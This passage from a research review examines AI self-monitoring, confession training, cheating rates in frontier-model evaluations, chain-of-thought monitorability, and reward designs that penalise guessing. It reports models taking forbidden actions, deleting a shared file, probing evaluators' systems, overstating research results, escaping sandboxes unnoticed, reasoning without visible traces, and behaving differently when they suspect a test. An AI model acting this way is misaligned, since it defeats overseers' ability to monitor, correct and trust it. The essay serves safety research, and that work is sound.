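Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic whose group has studied similar methods, doubts that confession training made the model more honest. Marks thinks training a model to report on itself could either correct a tendency to lie or give the model a place to write where it never lies, whatever it does elsewhere.

There is some evidence that honesty training carries over to new situations. Marks's group trained a model to be honest in ordinary conversation, and its average honesty across five unfamiliar tests rose from 27% to 52%. Three of those tests used models that other training had taught to lie. But according to Marks, such training helps only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. Earlier, another team taught a model to admit factual mistakes and found that it then also admitted to hidden objectives. In half of the training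 examples, the first answer was a deliberate lie, and without those lies the training had almost no effect.

The second way, creating a section of the model's output meant to contain only honest statements, has worked less well. Marks's group tried several methods of doing this, and none did better than making the model more honest in general. The model told the same lies in the special section as outside it.

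These results make it hard to see how confession training could have increased honesty. OpenAI applied it to ordinary training tasks, which gave the model little reason to lie in a confession. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training and improved modestly. Marks suspects that the model mainly learned to write more thorough reports.

OpenAI's researchers accept this may be part of the explanation but think honesty may have improved too. They point to the experiment with the weak judge, in which the model confessed more and more even though it had a reason to deceive. That experiment had no comparison run without confession training. Marks doubts that the confession rate would have fallen in such a run. If it would not have, the training may have done less than it seems.

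The disagreement matters a great deal for concerns about deliberate deception, but less for self-monitoring. A model that checks its answer against more of its instructions and finds more violations is monitoring itself better, even if it was never inclined to lie.

### Does confession training affect the answers?

Asking for a confession can't change an answer the model has already given. Training the model to confess might change its later answers, even if answers and confessions are rewarded separately, because the same network produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training could in theory make a model worse at its main task. Testing this requires comparing the trained model with a copy that had the same training without confessions. OpenAI trained such a copy, but its announcement gives no figures for the accuracy of the two models' main answers.

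*Split Personality Training* avoids the risk by training honest self-reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer, so training it cannot affect the answer. If this works as well as confession training, better self-reports need not reduce task performance.

### Do stronger models cheat more?

If a trade-off between performance and self-monitoring extends to rule-following, stronger models should break the rules of their tasks more often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this pattern in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while following rules about what it may do. AISI counts a model as cheating if it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to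 reach its goal, even if it doesn't mean to deceive anyone.

All five models cheated in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

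AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter more. The differences among the OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 17%. That interval treats repeated attempts at the same task as independent, and would probably be wider if they were correlated.

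The rates are also minimums, because another language model searched the records for cheating and may have missed some. If stronger models cheat in less obvious ways, the searching model would miss more of their cheating, which could hide a rise in cheating as models become more capable.

Scoring can distort the picture in the opposite direction, because a test can count successful cheating as skill. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't treat either figure as reliable. But a test that misses cheating will overrate the models that cheat most, which alone could make strong performance seem to go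 with rule-breaking.

More recent models differ far more. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from the same test, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
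|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The newer models cheated less than the ones they replaced, contrary to what a simple trade-off would predict. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and its predecessor, Opus 5, in 14.1%. The intervals are wide, but the one for Opus 5.5 (1.2% to 7.8%) is well below Opus 5's rate. Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated in less than 20% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

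This clearly shows that a highly capable model doesn't have to cheat often, but not that greater capability reduces cheating. The developers may have trained the newer models specifically not to cheat, or those models may behave better because they recognize a test. A training reward might even increase cheating while other training reduces it, and the final rate would show only the net effect.

### What a cheating rate leaves out

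A cheating rate doesn't show whether the model knew it was cheating. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The run counts as cheating whether the agent never checked if anyone needed the file, which would be a failure of monitoring, or knew that someone did and deleted it anyway, which would be a failure of control.

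When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks these models may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

The reasoning traces are also inconclusive. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's trace gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to write out its reasoning, wrote no trace in 87% of its own. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. These overrides show that models knew they were cheating in at least some cases.

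A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model should have reported this, just as it should decline a question that has no answer. Instead, it kept trying to cheat, and set off a security alert when it tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside.

AISI's self-report results look much worse than OpenAI's, but the two measured different things. OpenAI checked whether the confession described the misbehaviour, so a model could count as having confessed even if it defended what it did. The same reply would count against the model where AISI checked whether it had called the action wrong. OpenAI's report format also makes the model list its instructions before judging itself, whereas AISI asked about prohibited or suspicious actions in general. Asking AISI's models for a full confession after the same runs would show how much of the gap comes from the difference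 in questions.

Older evidence suggests that models know the rules they break. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models that had exploited flaws in the scoring rejected such strategies when asked about them, and showed that they understood what users wanted. However, a model may recognize a rule afterwards without having had it in mind at the time, like Duncan's volunteers, who could often state the rules they had just neglected.

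A stronger test gives the model the relevant information before it acts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents could see their teammates' earlier work, which sometimes included a cheat labelled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. Ignorance is a poor explanation for copying a rejected cheat, although the label may not have made clear that cheating was the reason for the rejection.

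Vaid's results also suggest that a model's cheating rate depends on its situation. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. METR says the wording of the task can also change the rate. Gray Swan's ranking therefore applies to its 25 scenarios, and the gaps between models could be quite different in others.

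### Overstated research reports

AI agents that do research write up their own results, so they produce self-reports without being asked to confess. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of such agents by the research group Epoch AI. Each agent had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the model had never seen. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computer time. The best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

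These capable models did long, difficult work and then gave a misleading account of it. We would expect this kind of failure if there were a trade-off, but the test can't show that there is one without weaker models or shorter projects for comparison. Weak results also leave more room for exaggeration, since an agent that had matched the human method could hardly have overstated its success by as much.

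A research write-up also lacks the protection that OpenAI gives to a confession. It is the main product of the work, and a model may have learned from training that readers and graders prefer a positive result. The agents may instead have believed what they wrote, for example because they mistook a lucky run for a real improvement. Comparing each claim with the agent's experimental records would help to tell these explanations apart. If the records plainly contradicted a claim, the agent either overlooked that evidence or left it out. A confession requested after the write-up might show which.

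## Does the reasoning trace still show self-monitoring as models improve?

Reasoning traces still show a good deal of self-monitoring, but they are becoming a less complete record of it. The strongest models of late 2026 can solve fairly hard problems without writing out any steps, so they may also be able to check or doubt an answer without showing it in the trace. Training can make traces more informative, and in one recent set of experiments it did so with no clear loss of accuracy.

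A model may monitor itself without showing it in the trace. When Li and Gu counted how often Qwen3-4B noticed missing information, they could count only the cases where it wrote this down. Suppose one model writes that information is missing for 80 of 100 unanswerable questions, and its successor does so for only 50 of them. The successor may have stopped noticing the problem in the other 30, or it may only have stopped writing about it. If it still declines to answer those 30, it has presumably detected something.

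A trace can also contain a doubt that plays no part in the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested one aspect of faithfulness by having models continue from successive points in their traces. They looked for passages that changed the probability of the eventual answer by more than ten percentage points. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, only 41.9% of traces on GPQA science questions contained such a passage. When the smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged who was in the wrong in everyday disputes, 15.0% of its traces did.

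The rest of the reasoning wasn't necessarily for show. A model may have settled on an easy answer before writing anything, or its reasoning may have moved the answer gradually, with no single passage changing it much. But a reader who finds "this might be wrong" in a trace can't assume the remark influenced what came next.

### Why traces might be informative

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful information in traces: the necessity and the propensity to think out loud.

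A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. It can return a result to the earlier layers only by writing it as a token and reading it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace. People can usually read the trace because models learn from human text to use words much as humans do.

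Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, but further training could change this propensity.

The argument that a model needs to write out its reasoning is weaker for self-monitoring than for problem solving. Calculating a phone bill may take many steps, but noticing that the rate is missing takes few, as does noticing a comma in a reply that shouldn't contain any. A model might therefore need to write down its calculation but not its doubts. Any doubts that do appear in a trace may be there mostly out of habit.

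The way developers reward models may encourage that habit, or at least not discourage it. Korbak and colleagues point out that because rewards for correct answers don't depend on the trace, it can contain things that a model has learned not to show in its answers. They are mainly concerned with intentions to misbehave, but the same applies to doubt. A model that answers "I don't know" gets no reward, but it can write the same words in the trace without losing any. This may be why researchers can see overrides at all.

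Korbak and colleagues also warned that traces could become less informative. With much more reinforcement learning, traces might drift away from readable English, and developers might reward models for writing traces that are short or look safe. Rewards for the final answer might also affect the trace, since the same network writes both. New architectures might do long reasoning internally, without writing it out. Researchers have since tested some of these possibilities.

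### Shorter traces and reinforcement learning

Longer reasoning usually makes models more accurate on hard problems. If it also makes their traces easier to monitor, performance and visible reasoning rise together, which counts against a simple trade-off. Anwar and colleagues instead trained GPT-OSS-120B to write less. The model earned a point for each correct answer, but when all eight attempts at a question were correct, those longer than the median lost up to a point.

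Another language model then scored the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow them, and for coverage, meaning whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The overall score was

monitorability = √(legibility × coverage)

| Training to shorten traces | GPQA monitorability | GPQA accuracy | AIME monitorability | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
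| None | 3.79 | 50.4% | 3.87 | 77.9% |
| 100 steps | 3.62 | 46.5% | 3.73 | 60.8% |
| 200 steps | 3.48 | 44.3% | 3.63 | 58.8% |

The median trace on GPQA questions shrank from 681 tokens to 230. Accuracy and monitorability both fell, whereas in a trade-off one would rise as the other fell. The drop in monitorability is modest, though, and shorter traces tend to score lower on coverage regardless of what else changes. The 19-point drop in accuracy on AIME is more striking, and suggests that the model had stopped writing out reasoning it needed, which is consistent with the argument from necessity.

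Length alone doesn't make a trace informative. Anwar and colleagues also trained models with a reward for every token in the trace. This repaired the shortened traces about as well as their own method did, but it didn't work as well elsewhere. On three tests of whether a model would answer harmful requests, it did not help other models predict from a partial trace whether the response would be safe. The length reward had little room to work in these tests, because the traces were already close to their 500-token limit.

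The effect of reinforcement learning on traces also varies. Earlier work had found that traces become easier to monitor early in training with verifiable rewards, although nobody had trained for this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this across model families and subjects and found that the benefit depended strongly on the training data, especially on its diversity and on examples of following instructions. They also found that traces were less monitorable on harder tasks. A stronger model could therefore seem less monitorable just because people give it harder work, unless researchers compare models on the same tasks.

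### Reasoning without a trace

The evidence of decline comes from what models can do without a trace. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without writing a trace, and the second is controllability, its ability to follow instructions about its own trace. OpenAI found controllability to be low across leading models in March 2026, but reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can raise it.

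Reasoning without a trace improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the version that exists before any training to follow instructions or to reason. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each actual next token)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity throughout pretraining, so this cause of less informative traces is present before any training that rewards correct answers, and changing the reward would not remove it.

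draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and found that base models with lower perplexity strongly tended to become models that reason better without a trace. These models differ in other ways too, so a correlation across them can't isolate the effect of perplexity. draganover also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If so, Astra can carry out longer chains of steps internally, and Korbak's argument from necessity covers fewer of its tasks.

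AISI has tracked such properties in its pre-release tests of models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) summarizes the results. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures.

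| Measure | Earlier models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Below 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model code-named DERWENT) |

The maths result is the most relevant to reasoning traces. A problem that takes a strong student six minutes is a routine exercise, while one that takes 40 minutes is a serious competition problem. If the comparison carries over to other subjects, the strongest model could now do many everyday tasks without writing out its reasoning.

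However, this shows only what a model can leave out of its trace. The model may still write out reasoning that it could omit. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that its Gemini 4 Argon generally still writes out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. A direct test would measure how often monitors miss real problems when they read the traces of successive models.

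The sandbox figures concern the monitoring of actions, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts as part of monitorability. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor in this test saw only the model's actions, so the result doesn't show whether traces have become less informative. A monitor that also read the trace might have caught more.

The 45% counts only the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out. It refused to take part in 64% of the test runs, so it left the sandbox unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, running in the weakest of the simulated sandboxes. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. The rise from earlier models is still large, but it did not continue with DERWENT, the latest model that AISI tested. According to 凤凰网, AISI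 considers monitoring still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that it performed better than earlier models but could be harder to monitor. This looks like a trade-off between performance and what outsiders can see. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning may also be able to check its solution that way. Its traces could then contain fewer doubts while its stated confidence, abstentions and reports of broken rules stayed just as accurate. As models improve, measures based on those outputs will be better evidence of self-monitoring than counts of doubts in traces.

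### Models that suspect a test

Those outputs can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI reports that, in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to break a rule. A model that checks its work and admits its mistakes in such an evaluation may be doing so because it suspects a test, and may be less careful in ordinary use.

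A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. But 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models that sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were being monitored. Such changes need not make a model look better. A model that treats a simulated computer system as a game might break a rule there because nothing real is at stake, yet follow the same rule in real work.

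When the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, too few runs remain to compare its behavior with and without suspicion. Of 500 runs, about 20 would be free of suspicion. If the model broke its rules in 3% of such runs, researchers would more likely than not see no violations among the 20. Those runs would also tend to be the most realistic, so any difference in behavior might come from the scenario rather than the suspicion. Researchers could learn more by varying how realistic the details are within the same scenario, or by examining records of ordinary use.

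The problem is most serious for tests that tempt a model to cheat, and for confessions made after such tests. It is less serious for maths problems with a missing figure, which look much like something a student might type in by mistake. A model may still recognize the style of a well-known benchmark, but it has less reason to think that its honesty is being tested.

Traces also help researchers discover test awareness, as Korbak and colleagues noted in 2025. If future models write down less of their reasoning, a figure below 96% could mean that test awareness is less common, or only that it appears less often in the traces.

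### Training for more informative traces

Korbak and colleagues mostly discussed how developers might preserve monitorability. Anwar and colleagues tried to increase it, by rewarding traces that help a reader predict the answer. For each question, the model writes a group of traces, each followed by an answer. The reward for a trace is

reward = log(probability of its answer after this trace ÷ average probability of that answer after each trace in the group) ÷ length of the answer

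Suppose there are two traces, and the answer that followed the first has a probability of 0.9 after that trace and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the answer were equally likely after either trace, reading the trace would not help a monitor predict the answer, and the reward would be zero. Averaged over many questions, this log ratio estimates the mutual information between trace and answer, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question.

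The method uses no correct answers and no verdicts from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one particular monitor. Traces in the most informative quarter of each group all get the same reward, which focuses training on the less informative ones. A penalty limits how far training can change which answers follow a given trace, so that the words in it keep their usual meaning. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), found that monitors generally became more accurate as this mutual information rose.

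The training started from the version of GPT-OSS-120B with shortened traces and restored 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA, 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME. It kept 80% of the token savings on GPQA. The table shows how accuracy changed.

| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, then monitorability training | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
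| Shortened traces | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Shortened traces, then monitorability training | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

Accuracy did not clearly fall. The one small drop, on GPQA, is well within the margin of error for 198 questions. On MMLU-Pro, which is more sensitive because it has over 6,000 questions, accuracy rose from both starting points. The penalty seems essential, though. Without it, GPQA accuracy after shortening and retraining was 27.4%, and the traces were nearly four times as long but less monitorable.

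The original model's average GPQA trace grew from 71 sentences to 115, which takes more computing time. The share of traces with a passage that clearly moved the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The method had larger effects on a small coding model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that Anwar and colleagues had trained to cheat on its tests without revealing this in its traces. They then tested whether a monitor could identify, from the traces alone, which programs had passed the visible tests by cheating.

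| Further training | Programs that cheated | Programs that really worked | Cheats caught | Other programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Monitorability training | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Monitorability training without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Undetected cheats fell from 85% of all programs to 17%. Most of the drop came from less cheating, since the monitor still missed over 60% of the cheats that remained. Anwar and colleagues swapped traces between the two versions and found that the trained model did better mainly because of the traces it wrote, which led even the earlier version to correct code. Performance and monitorability improved together, but in a model that earlier training had deliberately damaged. The result is stronger evidence that the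 damage is reversible than that an undamaged model would gain as much.

Anwar and colleagues say it isn't yet known how well the gains survive further training, particularly as models get better at reasoning without a trace. They also didn't measure self-monitoring, and the reward doesn't directly target it. The reward favours traces that predict the answer, so it should discourage overrides. But the model could make its trace match its answer either by abstaining when the trace expresses doubt or by leaving the doubt out of the trace. Counting both correct abstentions and overrides before and after the training would show which it had learned.

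## Does the reward cause the trade-off, and can training remove it?

Rewarding only correct answers pushes models towards guessing, and a different reward can reverse much of this effect with a small loss of accuracy. But the reward isn't the only cause of the trade-off, and some remedies just make a model decline more questions overall, including ones it could have answered.

### Why a correctness reward favours guessing

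If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is one in a thousand.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns this incentive into changes in the model. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the algorithm gives each attempt an "advantage":

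advantage = (reward for the attempt − mean reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question. It abstains four times, guesses wrongly three times and guesses right once, by luck. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65. Every other attempt gets −0.38, whether the model abstained or guessed wrongly.

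If the lucky guess had also been wrong, all eight attempts would have earned the same reward and the model would have learned nothing from the group. A wrong guess becomes less likely only when another attempt succeeds, and abstentions then become less likely too, so this reward can make guessing more likely relative to abstaining, but not less.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and an abstention still earns 0, the expected reward for answering is

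*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. Here are the same eight attempts under both rewards.

| Attempt | Number | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.26 |
| Wrong guess | 3 | 0 | −0.38 | −3 | −1.26 |
| Abstention | 4 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.63 |

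With the penalty, the three wrong guesses outweigh the lucky one, so training favours abstaining. Abstaining is correct here because only one guess in four was right, which is below the threshold. Beam's training set that threshold at 50%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about benchmarks. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. If both can answer 60 of 100 questions and the guesser gets 4 of the other 40 right, the guesser wins 64 to 60. If the benchmark deducted a point for each error, the guesser would lose 60 to 28. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks keep penalizing uncertainty. Three of the paper's four authors, including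 Kalai, work at OpenAI.

A benchmark affects a model only through its developers, who may train on similar questions or release whichever version scores best. In the position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes these two routes and argues for scoring right, wrong and declined answers separately. Separate scoring would change which models look best, but it would change training only if developers also used it in training.

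### How large is the hallucination tax?

To test how strongly the incentive acts in practice, Song, Shi and Zhao trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems (*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, 2025). Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but all the problems were answerable, so that reply never earned a reward.

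Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Afterwards, the three larger models refused at most 9% of the questions in any of the three unanswerable test sets, and often 1% or fewer.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had made through changes such as deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. The model being trained earned 1 point for refusing an unanswerable problem and, as before, nothing for refusing an answerable one. Each cell in the table shows the result of training on answerable problems alone, followed by the result of training on the mixture.

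| Model | Refusals, altered maths problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

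The mixture restored refusals in the three larger models, but Song and colleagues are generous in calling the loss of accuracy minimal. Accuracy on AMC, a school maths competition, fell by 3 to 10 points, although the test set has only 40 problems. Needless refusals are unlikely to explain the whole loss, because the smallest model lost the most accuracy on AMC but learned almost no refusals on maths.

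The factual results are harder to interpret. A refusal rate of 99% on unanswerable factual questions is impressive only if the model still answers ordinary factual questions, but all five answerable test sets were about maths or science problems, so they didn't test this. The scoring also counted only the exact reply "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that explained what was missing would have scored as if it had guessed.

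A later experiment suggests that this matters. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on answerable problems and scored how well it handled incomplete ones, giving more credit for asking about the missing fact than for refusing. On the UMWP word problems, its score fell from 33.5 to 8.8 after the training, while its refusal rate rose slightly, from 72.6% to 74.1%. The two results are hard to reconcile, but they make it less certain that a correctness reward always removes a model's willingness to refuse.

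The habit of answering can also spread beyond the subject a model was trained on. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school maths, with no tools involved, made models more likely to call tools they didn't have.

Other parts of training can cause the same problem without rewarding correctness, as Tülu 3's imitation stage did. Kalai and colleagues also show that errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model only learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to make up at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

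### Paying for honest confidence

Abstaining is all or nothing, but a model can also give its best answer and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* after its reasoning and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

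*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right, which gives an expected reward of *p*². If that probability is 40%, the expected reward is 0.16 for stating 40% and −0.09 for stating 90%. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so the same reward favours both accuracy and calibration.

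RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence. The model should therefore guess and report 10% confidence, leaving the user to decide which answers to trust.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the evidence was often incomplete. They then tested the model on that task and on six datasets from other subjects.

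| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones before training with the correctness reward and didn't separate them at all afterward, so the training made this only slightly worse. The clearest harm is on the other subjects, where calibration error rose by 0.06 while accuracy hardly changed.

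Compared with the correctness reward, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point and raised AUROC by 0.19, so the model hadn't just learned to state lower confidence. Damani and colleagues also measured the correctness-trained model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to its answer tokens, and got an AUROC of 0.72. Those probabilities evidently carried information about the model's errors that its stated confidence left out.

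On maths, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first imitated 500 worked examples, which included uncertainty analyses from DeepSeek-R1, had even better calibration but lost a good deal of accuracy on other subjects. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage erased some of what the model had learned before.

### When the confidence reward backfires

RLCR's correctness reward and Brier penalty have to be in the right proportion. With the penalty alone, a model that states its true probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*). This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so the model can get a perfect score by answering nonsense with 0% confidence. With the correctness reward and twice the penalty, the expected reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and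 50%. The model then scores higher by answering nonsense with 0% confidence on any question it would probably get wrong.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn these tricks. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on HotpotQA questions with two passages removed, grouped by difficulty, and on the easier part of DeepMath, a set of hard maths problems.

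| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model most often stopped attempting the questions it was least likely to get right, sometimes replying "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On DeepMath it stopped attempting problems entirely, possibly because early in training it had less than a 50% chance of solving most of them and so stopped before it could improve. On an easier maths set, the same reward barely reduced accuracy.

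Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking", meaning the model gets its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The name fits on DeepMath. But when a question depends on a missing passage, "Unknown" may be the best reply, and a doctor or lawyer might prefer it to an answer with a one-in-five chance of being right. The doubled penalty works much like an error penalty with a threshold of 50%. Whether the result is a failure depends on whether someone wanted the model to attempt those questions.

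Training with RLCR's reward gave accuracy within about two points of training with the correctness reward in every group of questions, and the correctness reward left the model most overconfident. Tan and colleagues prove that another reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, but the model trained with it scored only 33% on the easier DeepMath problems.

### SURE: stopping when something is missing

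The reward can also depend on the reasoning trace. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) took their idea from how people handle incomplete questions, which they first measured in an experiment with 126 people recruited online. They analysed the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person judged three maths questions and three common-sense ones as "answerable" or "not definitively answerable", after seeing examples of both. They then typed either the answer or what was missing. Some questions were worth more points, and so a larger bonus.

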